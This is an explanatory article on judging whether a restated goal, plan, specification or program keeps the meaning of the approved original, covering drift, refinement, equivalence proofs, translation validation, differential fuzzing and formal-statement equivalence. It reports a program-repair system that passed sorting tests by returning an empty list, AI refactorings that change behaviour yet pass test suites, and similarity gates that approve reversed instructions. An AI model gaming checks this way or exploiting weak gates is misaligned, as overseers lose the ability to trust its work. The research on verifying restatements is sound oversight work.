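# Judging whether a restated goal, plan or specification means the same as the approved one

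## What does it mean for a restatement to keep the meaning of the original?

A restatement is a new version of an approved text that its writer presents as meaning the same thing. For example, a programmer may write code from a plain-English requirement that a client approved, a commission may reword a legislature's statute to make it easier to read, or an AI agent may work from its own summary of an instruction. The overseer, who is the person who approved the original, then depends on the restatement. Any change of meaning between the two is called drift, whether or not anyone intended it.

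Lawyers and engineers have long dealt with drift in meaning, and AI has made it more pressing. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes how programmers who used to write code themselves now supervise agents that write whole features from a short prompt, and how many accept the result with little or no review. A person or program then has to judge whether the code matches what the prompt meant.

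The judge can compare a restatement with the approved text or with the overseer's intent, which the text may express badly. The two comparisons can give different results. In Lahiri's example, the request is to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one programmer keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another removes every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. Both follow a fair reading of the text, but at least one misses what the user had in mind. A restatement can also depart from the text and come closer to the intent. Suppose an overseer approves a rule for deleting old customer records while thinking only of closed accounts, and a restatement adds the words "for closed accounts". The overseer may welcome the addition, but it is still a change, and an overseer who believes the wording means the same as before has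 no reason to look for it.

Software engineers call these comparisons verification and validation. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) credits the distinction to Barry Boehm, who in 1984 separated building the product right (verification) from building the right product (validation). A program verifier is software that proves that code meets a specification on every possible input. It does only verification, because its input includes the specification but not the request the specification was written from.

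Intent is the harder standard because nobody can look it up. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, represent the user's intent mathematically as a set of acceptable results, but note that only the user knows what is in it. Lahiri likewise holds that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is right. A restatement can sometimes be compared exactly with the approved text, but comparing it with intent requires asking the overseer at some point, or guessing what the overseer intended.

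### Meaning as a set of permitted cases

Comparing meanings exactly requires something to compare other than the words. In program verification, this is usually behaviour. Dai and colleagues, for example, define a specification's meaning as the set of input–output pairs it admits, so two specifications mean the same when their sets are identical. The same can be done for ordinary instructions by listing the situations that could arise and what someone might do in them, then marking the actions the text permits in each situation.

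Write A for the set of cases that the approved text permits and R for the set that the restatement permits. Four terms follow.

- The restatement is equivalent if R and A are the same set.
- It is weaker if R contains some case that is not in A, so that it permits something the approved text rules out.
- It is stronger if A contains some case that is not in R, so that it rules out something the approved text permits.
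- It is a refinement if everything in R is also in A (in symbols, R ⊆ A).

A restatement can be both weaker and stronger than the original if it permits one case that the original ruled out and rules out another that the original permitted. A refinement is never weaker, so even a long chain of refinements permits nothing that the approved text ruled out.

Dai and colleagues use a small programming task to show how a specification can be weaker or stronger than the request. The program must find the last position in a list at which a number is smaller than the one before it, and return −1 if there is no such position. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 the right answer is 1, since programmers count positions from zero. One candidate specification is weaker than the request because it accepts every right answer but also accepts −1 for this list. Another describes the position correctly but leaves out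 the −1 rule. It is stronger than the request because it rejects −1 even when no number is smaller than the one before it and −1 is the only right answer.

Much of the technical literature uses "sound" and "complete" for these relations, but sources differ on which is which. Dai and colleagues call a specification sound when everything it admits is intended. *SpecRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write specifications, calls a specification sound when it admits everything the program does, which is nearly the reverse. "Weaker" and "stronger" are less likely to cause this confusion.

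None of these terms has a fixed meaning until people agree on what counts as behaviour. *CSP Refinement*, a page from the documentation of the checking program FDR, gives the example of replacing a weak aluminium rivet with a stronger iron one. Whether this is a valid refinement depends on which properties matter. It is valid in a bridge, but not in an aircraft, where weight is critical.

### A worked example

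An approved text might read, "Delete customer records older than seven years unless a legal hold applies, once the manager confirms." A legal hold is a duty to preserve documents that may be needed in a dispute or investigation. Records aged 4, 6 and 8 years, each with or without a hold and with or without the manager's confirmation, give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cases. The approved text permits deletion in only one of them.

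| Version | Cases in which it permits deletion | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Approved text | 8 years, no hold, confirmed | 1 |
| Hold clause dropped | 8 years, confirmed, with or without a hold | 2 |
| "five years" for "seven years" | 6 or 8 years, no hold, confirmed | 2 |
| "once you notify the manager" for "once the manager confirms" | 8 years, no hold, confirmed or not | 2 |
| "unless" and "once" exchanged | 8 years, hold, not confirmed | 1 |
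| "Never delete customer records" | none | 0 |

(The "notify" row assumes that the manager has been told in every case.) The three versions that permit two deletions are all weaker than the approved text, and each permits a different extra deletion. The version with "unless" and "once" swapped reads: "Delete customer records older than seven years once a legal hold applies, unless the manager confirms." It permits one deletion, as the approved text does, but in a different case. This makes it weaker in one case and stronger in another, so anyone who compared only the totals would accept it.

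The result depends on which cases are on the list. If the list had contained only records aged 4 and 8 years, "five years" and "seven years" would have permitted the same deletions and looked equivalent. The twelve cases also don't distinguish "older than seven years" from "at least seven years", because no record on the list is exactly seven years old. A list like this can prove that two texts differ, but it can't prove that they agree on cases it leaves out. No procedure can determine, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent.

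The restatement "never delete" permits no deletion that the approved text rules out, so it is a refinement by the definition above, but it is useless to an overseer who wants old records gone. The same problem occurs in CSP, a notation that describes a system by the sequences of events it can take part in. Under the simplest CSP definition, system A refines system B if B can perform every sequence that A can. STOP, a system that never does anything, therefore refines every system and satisfies every safety requirement, as *CSP Refinement* acknowledges.

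CSP solves this with a second, stricter definition that also records which events a system can refuse at each point. A refinement may refuse only what the original could refuse. In the records example, this means counting "keep the record" as an action, alongside "delete the record". The approved text commands deletion, so keeping the eight-year-old record is a breach when there is no hold and the manager has given confirmation. "Never delete" permits that breach, so it is no longer a refinement. If the approved text had opened with "You may delete", keeping every record would have complied with it.

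Meyer and Weber (2025), in *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics*, reach a similar conclusion using separate tests. They describe a program by the inputs it must accept and the results that are acceptable for each. They call a version specialized if it only narrows the original, by allowing fewer inputs or fewer results. They reserve the word refinement for a version that still accepts every input the original accepted, and a version implements the original only if it also delivers a result for every input it accepts. Their program Infeasible accepts every input but never produces a result, so it counts as a refinement but not as an implementation. For an overseer, this means checking that the restatement permits nothing new and that the work still gets done.

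An empty result can also satisfy a specification that requires too little. Suppose the request is to sort a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. Amster and colleagues observe that a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The missing requirement is that the output contain the same items as the input.

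*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of anecdotes, describes how researchers at MIT Lincoln Lab tested GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by random variation and selection, on a sorting program with a bug. Their tests measured whether the output was in order. GenProg's "repair" made the program always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted. Experts reading a specification can miss the same gap. Lahiri reports that reviewers had labelled as "strong" a specification for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and an empty list satisfies that too. The corrected specification required an element to be in the result if and only if it appears in both lists.

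The classification of the sorting case depends on what the overseer approved. If the overseer approved the request to sort, the specification is a weaker restatement of it, and comparing the two texts would reveal the fault. If the overseer approved the specification itself, the empty list satisfies the approved text and conflicts only with the intent behind it.

### The common kinds of drift

Most of the changes that matter are small, and they fall into a few recurring kinds.

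- A condition disappears, as when the legal hold drops out of the deletion rule. Adding a condition can do as much harm. In one of Amster and colleagues' examples the request is to swap two integers, and the altered specification covers only inputs where the first integer is zero, which leaves the program free to do anything with all the others. An extra condition on a permission narrows it, while an extra condition on a promise loosens it.
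- The scope changes. "Customer records" becomes "records" and takes in the staff files, or "every" becomes "some". Another of the *claimcheck* examples asks for the front element of an array to be removed, and a single wrong index in the specification removes the last one instead.
- The strength changes: "must" turns into "should", "confirm" into "notify", "seven" into "five", "more than" into "at least".
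- The order changes. "Delete the old records, then ask the manager to confirm" contains the same two steps as the approved text. The twelve cases above would not reveal the difference, because they record whether the manager confirmed and not when. To catch it, the overseer has to put sequence on the list of behaviours.
- The statement becomes trivially true. "Each customer record may be deleted or kept" is a rule nobody can break, and it permits deletion in all twelve cases. Meyer and Weber have a program of this sort too, called Havoc, which accepts any input and guarantees nothing about the result. A rule can also become empty because its condition never arises, such as one for records that are older than seven years and were created last week.

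Beside these stand any number of changes that do no harm. Amster and colleagues merge two clauses of the integer-swapping specification into one with an "and", and the new version guarantees exactly what the old one did. A judge that rejected every edited text would catch all the drift and would be of little use, because it would reject this as well. (Logical equivalence brings difficulties of its own when the texts are in ordinary language.)

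### Why word overlap is a poor guide

Two texts can use all the same words and still differ in meaning. The usual measure of word overlap, the Jaccard index, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that occur in either. The approved deletion rule has 16 distinct words. Replacing "seven" with "five" leaves 15 shared words out of 17, an overlap of 0.88. Swapping "unless" and "once" keeps the same words, so the overlap is 1, even though the changed rule deletes exactly the records under legal hold.

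Another restatement is "Erase client files past their seventh anniversary, except any under legal hold, after the manager approves." In a firm where client files and customer records are the same thing, this permits what the approved text permits. The two texts share 4 words out of 28, an overlap of 0.14.

An edit that reverses a text's meaning can overlap more with the original than a faithful restatement does. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), an audit of the similarity thresholds that some AI agent systems use as checks, compared such reversals with faithful restatements in different words. The reversals had a mean overlap of 0.715 with the original, and the restatements had a mean overlap of 0.062. This happens because adding a "not", softening a "must" or changing a quantity alters only a word or two, while a faithful rewording replaces nearly every word.

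More sophisticated measures have some of the same problem. Many systems compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* found that in ordinary test material, embeddings can appear to do worse than if they ignored negation, because they respond so strongly to shared words. This effect disappeared or reversed when the test held word overlap constant, so the common claim that embeddings cannot represent negation at all is too strong. *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) tested sentence pairs matched for overlap and found that methods using a separate embedding of each sentence did worse than a method using a model's processing of both sentences together, even after 49,000 training pairs. The pairs came from one style of paraphrase test, not from plans or specifications, but the result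 still favours a judge that reads the approved text and the restatement together over one that compares separate embeddings of them.

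## How can two programs be shown to behave alike?

When the approved text and its restatement are both programs, a judge can run them on the same inputs and compare the results, or try to prove that the results will always agree. Programmers have long needed such checks because they often refactor working code, which means rewriting it to make it clearer or faster without meaning to change what it does. They increasingly give this work to AI models.

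### Why no method works for every pair

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever. A perfect equivalence checker could be used to solve it, so none can exist.

To see why, take any program P and any input x, and write two small programs. The first ignores its own input, runs P on x, and then returns 0. The second returns 0 immediately. If P stops on x, both programs always return 0, so they are equivalent. If P runs forever, the first program never returns anything, so they are not equivalent. The checker's answer would reveal whether P stops on x. The same problem arises if the checker ignores runs that never finish. If the first program returns 1 instead of 0, the two disagree exactly when P stops, so the checker would still solve the halting problem.

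This rules out only a checker that answers correctly for every pair. A checker may still answer "don't know" for some pairs, or handle only a limited class of programs. For example, the question is decidable for programs without loops or recursion (functions that call themselves), as Sayedoff and Strichman (2022) note in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)*. If such a program works on numbers of fixed size, it has finitely many inputs and always finishes, so in principle someone could try every input. In practice there are usually too many. Two 32-bit integers can take 2⁶⁴ combinations, about 18 billion billion.

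### Asking a solver for a difference

Suppose an overseer approves code that computes the midpoint of two integers as (a+b)/2, and a refactoring changes it to a+(b−a)/2. The two formulas are equal in school algebra, but they can give different results with 32-bit integers. These can only hold values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, and on ordinary hardware a sum above the maximum wraps round to the bottom of the range, which amounts to subtracting 4,294,967,296.

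With a = b = 2,000,000,000, the sum should be 4,000,000,000 but wraps to −294,967,296, and half of that is −147,483,648. The new formula adds half of zero to a and returns 2,000,000,000. The restatement is closer to what the overseer presumably wanted, but it behaves differently from the approved code.

A solver can find this difference without running either version. A solver is a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. Here the formula combines four conditions, in which every letter stands for a 32-bit integer and the arithmetic wraps:

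- 0 ≤ a ≤ b
- x = (a+b)/2
- y = a+(b−a)/2
- x ≠ y

The solver translates these into relations between individual bits. It sets some bits to 0 or 1 and works out which other bits follow. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the combination that caused it, so as not to repeat it, and backs up. Here x and y can differ only if the sum passes 2,147,483,647, which sets the leftmost bit of the result and makes it negative. One solution is a = b = 1,073,741,824, for which the old formula gives −1,073,741,824 and the new one gives 1,073,741,824.

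If no values satisfy the formula, the solver has proved that the two versions agree. This happens when b is limited to at most 1,073,741,823, because the sum then always fits. The proof covers about 576 million billion pairs of inputs without running any of them. The conditions on the inputs matter as much as the formulas. Without 0 ≤ a ≤ b, the solver could return a = 1 and b = 0, where the old formula gives 0 and the new one gives 1, because integer division drops fractions.

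Ordinary tests would probably miss the overflow. A programmer might try 0 and 10, then 3 and 8, and get the same answers from both versions. Binary search, a common use of midpoints, finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle of the part that remains. There, a and b are positions in the list, so their sum overflows only if the list has more than about a billion items.

The same approach works for whole functions. Sayedoff and Strichman describe a standard template in which a small program gives both functions the same unspecified input and asserts that their outputs are equal. Any tool that can verify a single program can then try to prove the assertion or find an input that breaks it. But this method makes no use of the similarity between the two versions, and loops can make the combined program very hard to analyse.

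### Regression verification

Most restatements of a program leave most of it unchanged. Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman, who coined the term regression verification, built a method on this fact. Their paper *Regression verification* gives three reasons why comparing similar programs should be easier than proving one program correct. Nobody has to specify what the program should do, the problem splits naturally into smaller ones, and the two versions' loops can usually be compared using the same automatic assumption. Not needing a specification saves a lot of work because, as Strichman and Godlin argue in an earlier position paper, describing what code should do is often as difficult as writing it.

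Their tool pairs each function in the old program with its counterpart in the new one. It starts with functions that call no others and works up to the functions that call them. Once it has proved that a pair agrees, it replaces every call to either function with the same placeholder. The checker assumes only that the placeholder gives equal outputs for equal inputs, so it never has to analyse the code of those functions again.

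The tool rewrites loops as recursive functions and uses placeholders for their inner calls too. For example, an old function might add the numbers from 1 to n by returning n + total(n−1), while the new one returns total(n−1) + n. Both return 0 when n is 0. With a placeholder U for the inner call, the tool compares n + U(n−1) with U(n−1) + n, which are equal whatever number U returns. This proves that the outer calls agree by assuming that the inner ones do. As in mathematical induction, the assumption is valid because the simplest calls agree and each larger call depends only on smaller ones. Replacing the inner calls leaves a short program without loops, which a solver can handle.

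The method can fail when the two versions make different inner calls. Sayedoff and Strichman give two ways of computing Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Given 4, one version calls itself on 3 and 2, while the other calls itself on 2 and 1. The placeholders don't match, so the proof fails even though the versions are equivalent. Expanding one call in the first version by a single step makes the calls match, and the 2022 tool can find such expansions. But no expansion helps if one version sums a list from front to back and the other from back to front. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence of drift unless the tool also produces an input on which the versions differ.

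Even a successful proof establishes only partial equivalence, meaning that the versions return the same output whenever both finish. A program that never finishes is partially equivalent to every other program, much as STOP refines every system under the simplest CSP definition. An overseer therefore needs a separate check that the new version still finishes.

Sometimes an overseer doesn't need two programs to agree fully. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that should shrink a box by a fixed margin but fails to reduce the height. A new version fixes this, so a full comparison reports the fix as a difference. But the only code that calls the function reads just the width, which the fix doesn't change. The paper therefore uses conditional equivalence, which requires agreement only where the old version already had some chosen property,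 and compares only the results that the property concerns.

Their system asks an AI model to write a contract for the old function, such as "the new width is the old width minus 2". A program verifier then checks that the old function obeys the contract, so a wrong guess by the model does no harm. Another check compares the new function with the contract. On EqBench-C, a collection of paired C programs, the system never certified a non-equivalent pair as equivalent. It also found nine pairs that the collection's makers had wrongly labelled as equivalent, which suggests treating scores based on such labels with some caution.

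### Checking each run of a compiler

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor, usually rearranging it to run faster. Its output is a restatement of that code that almost nobody reads. Proving that a compiler always translates correctly is a huge task. LLVM, for example, the basis of many widely used compilers, has about 2.6 million lines of code.

In 1998 Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed translation validation, which checks each translation instead of the compiler. After every run, a separate tool compares the compiler's input with its output. The compiler may still contain bugs, but a bug matters to a user only if it affects the program being compiled, and then the tool may catch it.

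*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for LLVM that turns a function's code before and after optimization into formulas, then uses a solver to look for an input on which the new version does something the old one did not permit. This tests whether the new version refines the old one. Requiring equivalence would be too strict, because programming languages deliberately leave some behaviour open. In an example from Lopes and Regehr's *Alive2 Part 1*, one function divides x by y, and another does the same but returns 8888 when y is 0. LLVM places no requirements on the result of dividing by zero, so returning 8888 is acceptable and the second function refines the first. The reverse does not hold, because the first function does not guarantee 8888 when y is 0.

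The midpoint example shows how much this depends on the language. In Java, integers wrap on overflow, so (a+b)/2 and a+(b−a)/2 can give different results. The C standard does not define what happens when a signed integer overflows. In C, for inputs with 0 ≤ a ≤ b, replacing (a+b)/2 with a+(b−a)/2 is therefore a refinement, but the reverse replacement is not. In Python, integers grow as large as necessary, and the two formulas agree for every pair of integers under whole-number division.

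Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on the optimizations in LLVM's own test suite and reported 47 new bugs, although LLVM passed those tests. Many of the tests check only for an expected feature of the output. Lopes and Regehr give the example of a test that looks for a "shift" instruction in place of a division but doesn't check that the new code computes the same result.

Other bugs came from disagreement about what the original code meant. LLVM's manual was vague about how one instruction for choosing between two values should treat an undefined value. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible readings and found that different parts of the compiler used different ones. The finished program could therefore be wrong even if each part preserved the meaning as its programmers understood it. The remedy was for LLVM's developers to agree on one reading and amend the manual.

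Alive2 often fails to reach a verdict. Lopes and colleagues compiled five real programs, including the database SQLite, and checked about 24,400 pairs of functions that optimization had changed. Adding up the results for the five programs gives these totals:

| Result | Pairs of functions |
|---|---|
| Refinement confirmed | 5,364 |
| Refinement violated | 84 |
| Solver ran out of time | 5,472 |
| Solver ran out of memory | 462 |
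| Code used a feature Alive2 did not support | 12,840 |

Even the first row holds only conditionally, because Alive2 follows loops for a set number of rounds and can miss a difference that appears later. When Lopes and colleagues tried it on 36 known LLVM bugs, it caught 29. Catching one of the seven it missed would have required following a loop for about 65,000 rounds.

### Running both versions on many inputs

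Differential fuzzing tests two versions of a program without trying to prove that they behave alike. A program called a fuzzer generates many inputs, runs both versions on each, and compares the outputs. A single mismatch shows that the versions differ, and anyone can reproduce the difference by running both on the same input.

Generating useful inputs is the hard part. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) has an AI model write an input generator for each task. For binary search, the generator produces sorted lists and an item to search for that is only sometimes in the list. The tool first tries the generator on 100 random byte strings and sends any errors back to the model to fix. The fuzzer then keeps varying the inputs, favouring those that reach parts of either program that earlier inputs missed. By default it stops after 1,000 different inputs or 60 seconds.

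Dristi and Dwyer tested the tool on 500 pairs of Python and Java programs. It detected every non-equivalent pair in which the second program was a copy of the first with one small edit, and 92% of those in which the second program was a separate solution to the same task. The correct labels came from existing test suites, so a difference those tests missed would not have counted against the tool.

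Two versions that agree on 1,000 inputs may still differ on rare ones. A test of 1,000 inputs drawn independently at random will miss a difference that affects one input in 100,000 about 99% of the time. In the midpoint example, a fuzzer that draws a and b from the full range of non-negative integers finds the overflow almost at once, because about half of all pairs trigger it, but one that draws only numbers below a billion will never find it. Tracking which parts of the code have run doesn't help, because neither formula has any branches and a single test runs all of it.

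### What the judge observes

Each of these methods compares some effects of a program and ignores others. The strict definition in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) requires that, on every input, the two versions return the same value or raise the same exception (an error signal that interrupts normal running), have the same effects outside the program, and either both stop or both run on. The paper's experiments check only that both versions give the same results on a project's existing tests. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) considers differences that other code using the program could detect. These include a changed output, a new exception or a change in stored data, but not a different internal structure.

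DIFUZZI is less strict about errors. It counts two versions as agreeing on an input if both fail, even if they fail in different ways. It also compares only returned values and printed output, though Dristi and Dwyer hope to add other effects, including file writes. The omission would be serious for the record-deletion rule in the previous section, because two programs could both print "done" after deleting different records, and DIFUZZI would report perfect agreement.

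A program's effects on memory can also be hard to detect from its outputs. In *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, Berger, Briles and colleagues (2025) checked the part of LLVM that produces code for the ARM processors in most phones and found 45 new bugs. One involved code that replaces a single item in a list of 16. If the position was 16 or higher, the compiled program overwrote unrelated memory, which an attacker might be able to exploit. The overwritten data might not affect any output until much later, if at all, but translation validation caught the bug because its formulas included the contents of memory.

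Most comparisons also leave out how long a program takes to run. In *FrontierRefactor*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to make working software faster without changing its behaviour. Of the 774 rewrites that passed every check of behaviour, 208 ran more slowly than the original. One rewritten image reader took about thirty times as long. Whether a slowdown counts as drift depends on what the overseer approved. It may not matter for a monthly report, but a car's braking software has to respond in time. Timing can also leak secrets. If a password check stops at the first wrong character, an attacker can measure how long it takes and guess the password one character at a time, even though the check gives the same answers as a safer one.

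### How often AI rewrites change behaviour

In February 2026, Dristi and Dwyer used differential fuzzing to measure how often AI models change what code does when they refactor it (*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*). They took 364 Python programs from three standard collections of programming problems (HumanEval, MBPP and APPS) and asked six models to make each program faster and, separately, to make it simpler. They told the models to return the original unchanged if they could not rewrite it safely.

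This produced 4,368 rewrites, of which 3,538 remained after Dristi and Dwyer removed those that failed to compile or took too long. They ran each on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and counted a single mismatch as a change of behaviour. By this measure, 933 rewrites, or 26%, were not equivalent to the original. The share was 19% for GPT-4o, 22% for both Olmo-3 and Qwen-2.5, 26% for CodeLlama, 34% for StarChat2 and 35% for Codestral. Requests to simplify changed behaviour about as often as requests to speed up, although simplifying usually needs smaller edits.

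The three collections come with their own tests, and 202 of the 933 altered programs passed all of them.

| Collection | Average tests per problem | Rewrites that changed behaviour | Of these, passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 333 of 1,507 | 69 (21%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 194 of 766 | 42 (22%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 406 of 1,265 | 91 (22%) |

APPS has seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP, yet its tests missed about the same share. APPS programs are longer, and Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the tests exercise the same parts of the code. Adding tests of the same kind may therefore do little to reveal drift.

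All six models are now old. FrontierRefactor, from October 2026, tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 60 tasks with three attempts each. The share of rewrites that passed every behaviour check ranged from 57% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 80% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 at 79%. These figures look no better than the February ones, but the tasks were much harder. Some involved tens of thousands of lines of code, and half required rewriting the program in a different language. When the agents kept the original language, 86.5% of their rewrites passed.

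Many of the failures were narrow. One agent rewrote code for handling network addresses and passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks, failing only on some obscure rules for dividing networks. An overseer who looked at a few ordinary addresses would have seen nothing wrong. Some of the passing rewrites may also behave differently in ways the checks missed, since half of the tasks had 57 checks or fewer, far fewer than the number of inputs in the February study.

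A rewrite can also break code elsewhere in a project. In *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) examined 1,455 AI rewrites of files from 15 Java projects. Of these, 7.3% broke at least one other piece of code that relied on the file, for instance by changing how other code had to call a function. An automatic screen flagged 19.9% as possibly behaving differently, which called for closer review but did not confirm a failure. A broader warning, for changes to the parts of a file that other code depends on, applied to 93.8% of rewrites. It seems to have been far too sensitive, since 60 of the 65 rewrites with conclusive test results passed, and 50 of those 60 carried the warning.

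### When a proof breaks but the behaviour has not changed

Formal proofs can also raise false alarms, failing for a restatement that still means the same as the original. Mandiga and Li (2026) measured this in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* with a benchmark called RefactorProof. It uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Each task has a program, a specification, and a proof that the program meets the specification.

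Mandiga and Li applied simple edits to 185 programs, such as swapping the two sides of an addition, reversing an if–else choice, or moving a calculation into a separate helper function. They kept an edited program only if Lean could prove that it gave the same result as the original on every input, which left 458 versions. Then they ran the original proof on each version, keeping the specification unchanged.

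On average, the proofs supplied with the tasks held for 48% of the edited programs, but for only 4% when the edit moved code into a helper function. Proofs from three AI models trained to write them averaged 59% to 65% overall and 13% to 27% for the helper edits. These averages cover only the tasks for which each source had a valid proof, and the supplied proofs were mostly for very short programs. One supplied proof, for a program that returned the last digit of a number, unfolded the program's definition and relied on the calculation being there. The proof failed after the edit because the definition contained a call to the helper instead.

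A proof that the two programs were equivalent could still have extended the original guarantee to the new program. If the old program meets the specification on every input, and the new program always gives the same result, the new program meets the specification too. Mandiga and Li deliberately left the proof of equivalence out of the test to see whether the original proof would still work without it.

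Proving equivalence was sometimes harder than repairing the broken proofs. Lean's automatic search confirmed equivalence for only 50 of the 122 versions in which the edit had swapped the two sides of an operation such as addition. Nearly all the others were recursive programs, for which the proof often needs an induction that the search did not attempt. The repairs were often easy. In 139 cases where it might help, Mandiga and Li added the name of the new helper function to one line of the proof, which fixed 109 of them.

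## If two statements are logically equivalent, do they say the same thing?

Equivalence is a demanding standard for programs, because two programs must agree on every input to meet it. But two theorems can be logically equivalent even if they are about unrelated things.

Suppose a mathematician approves the statement "the square root of 2 is irrational", and an AI model asked to translate it into Lean writes "5 is prime" instead. An obvious check, looking for a proof that each statement implies the other, would accept this translation because Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already contains proofs of both. To show that the primality of 5 implies the irrationality of √2, a prover can ignore the assumption about 5 and cite the library's proof about √2. The other direction works the same way. As Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out in *SemantEq* (2026), any two theorems in the library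 pass this test. With a stronger prover, the test accepts even more unrelated pairs, because the prover can prove more statements outright.

A theorem holds in every case, so it rules out none. All theorems therefore permit the same cases, as do all rules that are impossible to break.

The problem now matters in practice because AI models do much of the work of translating ordinary language into formal statements, which is called formalization. The proof assistant Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the original. Nobody can read all the output, so developers rely on automatic judges and often use their verdicts to train the next model, which learns to write unfaithful statements if the judge accepts them.

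### The philosophers' version

Many twentieth-century philosophers explained the meaning of a sentence as the set of possible worlds, or ways things could be, in which it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives the examples "2+2=4" and "equilateral triangles are equiangular". If mathematical truths hold in every possible world, the two sentences mean the same thing on this account, even though only the first is about addition. Philosophers use "hyperintensional" to describe differences in content between sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds.

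These differences can affect what people believe. A 40% chance of success is the same as a 60% chance of failure, but people who read the first version are more inclined to expect success. An equivalent restatement could therefore change what an overseer expects.

Rudolf Carnap proposed a stricter standard, intensional isomorphism, in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947). Two sentences meet it if they have the same structure and each part of one is logically equivalent to the matching part of the other. "Lawyers are wealthy" and "attorneys are wealthy" meet the standard, but "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational" don't, because 5 and √2 are different numbers. Carnap used the standard to decide when two sentences express the same belief, as Church explains in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief* (1954).

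The standard rejects some harmless changes. "It's windy and rainy" and "it's rainy and windy" seem to say the same thing, but they fail the standard because their matching parts differ. Benson Mates argued in 1950 that even swapping synonyms can turn a truth into a falsehood. Nobody doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that lawyers are wealthy, but some philosophers doubt that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that attorneys are wealthy. Alonzo Church replied that the two claims would have the same translation in a language with a single word for both "lawyer" and "attorney". He concluded that the philosophers' doubt must be about the English words, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications of the Logistic Method*.

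W. V. Quine questioned whether synonymy was a clear enough notion to build on. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), he argued that attempts to explain it are circular because they rely on ideas, such as necessity or truth by meaning alone, that need to be explained through synonymy. Carnap defended the notion in "Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages" (1955). He argued that linguists could find out what a word means to a speaker by experiment, for instance by asking which real or imagined things the speaker would apply it to, and that the same concept of meaning applied even to a robot.

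Philosophers still disagree about how much to trust the feeling that two equivalent sentences say different things. Timothy Williamson thinks it is unreliable. People accept "Vera is a vixen because Vera is a female fox" and reject "Vera is a female fox because Vera is a vixen", although the two differ only by swapped synonyms.

Other philosophers hold that two sentences say the same thing only if they are true in the same worlds and have the same topic. This separates the sum from the triangles, and it also separates "Mary is eating an ice cream" from "Mary is eating an ice cream, and John is either eating chips or not", which are logically equivalent. But as one critic has objected, the theory has no rule for when two simple sentences share a topic, and an automatic judge would need one.

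### Listing the permitted changes

SemantEq, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, needs no general theory of topics because it lists the changes that a faithful rewording may make. It assumes that a trusted formal statement, called the reference, already exists, and compares a new candidate with it. The reference corresponds to the approved text and the candidate to the restatement.

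Two earlier tests, BEq and BEq+, also require a proof in each direction. They limit the methods a prover may use and check that the proof names the other statement, but this doesn't stop the trick with √2. In one pair, the reference says that if two closed sets have no point in common, in a space where distances are defined, then each lies inside an open set and these open sets don't overlap either. The candidate says only that if the closed sets have an empty intersection, they have no point in common, which is true by definition. BEq+ accepted the two as equivalent. Its proof of the reference named the candidate, but a library theorem was enough to prove the reference without it.

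SemantEq permits four kinds of step:

- **Logical rearrangement** changes how the basic claims fit together without adding or removing any, as when "A and B" becomes "B and A".
- **Bridge rewriting** replaces an expression with another that a library theorem states is equal or equivalent to it.
- **Change of variables** adds an unused variable or fills one in, as when "every number x has this property" becomes "7 has this property".
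- **Structural weakening** makes a statement claim less, for example by dropping one of two claims joined by "and", or by adding a condition. It also covers removing a condition that the others already imply.

A 1996 USA Mathematical Olympiad problem shows how bridges work. The reference adds 90 terms and multiplies the total by 1/90, while the candidate divides each term by 90 before adding. Two library equations connect them. The first rewrites (1/a)·b as b/a, and the second allows a sum to be divided term by term. The problem is to show that the result equals 1/tan 1°, but these steps leave that claim unchanged and don't prove it.

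A change of variables or a weakening can lose content, so SemantEq requires a chain of steps from the reference to the candidate and another chain back. For example, a weakening can turn "A and B" into "A". Returning to "A and B" would require adding B, and no step lets a prover add a claim merely because it is true.

Li and colleagues prove a version of this for chains that use no bridges. No such chain can lead from "every natural number is at least 0" to a version that adds "and every natural number equals itself". Such a chain uses only logical steps, which would remain valid whatever the symbols meant. But if "at least" held between all numbers and "equals" held between none, not even between a number and itself, the original statement would be true and the expanded version false.

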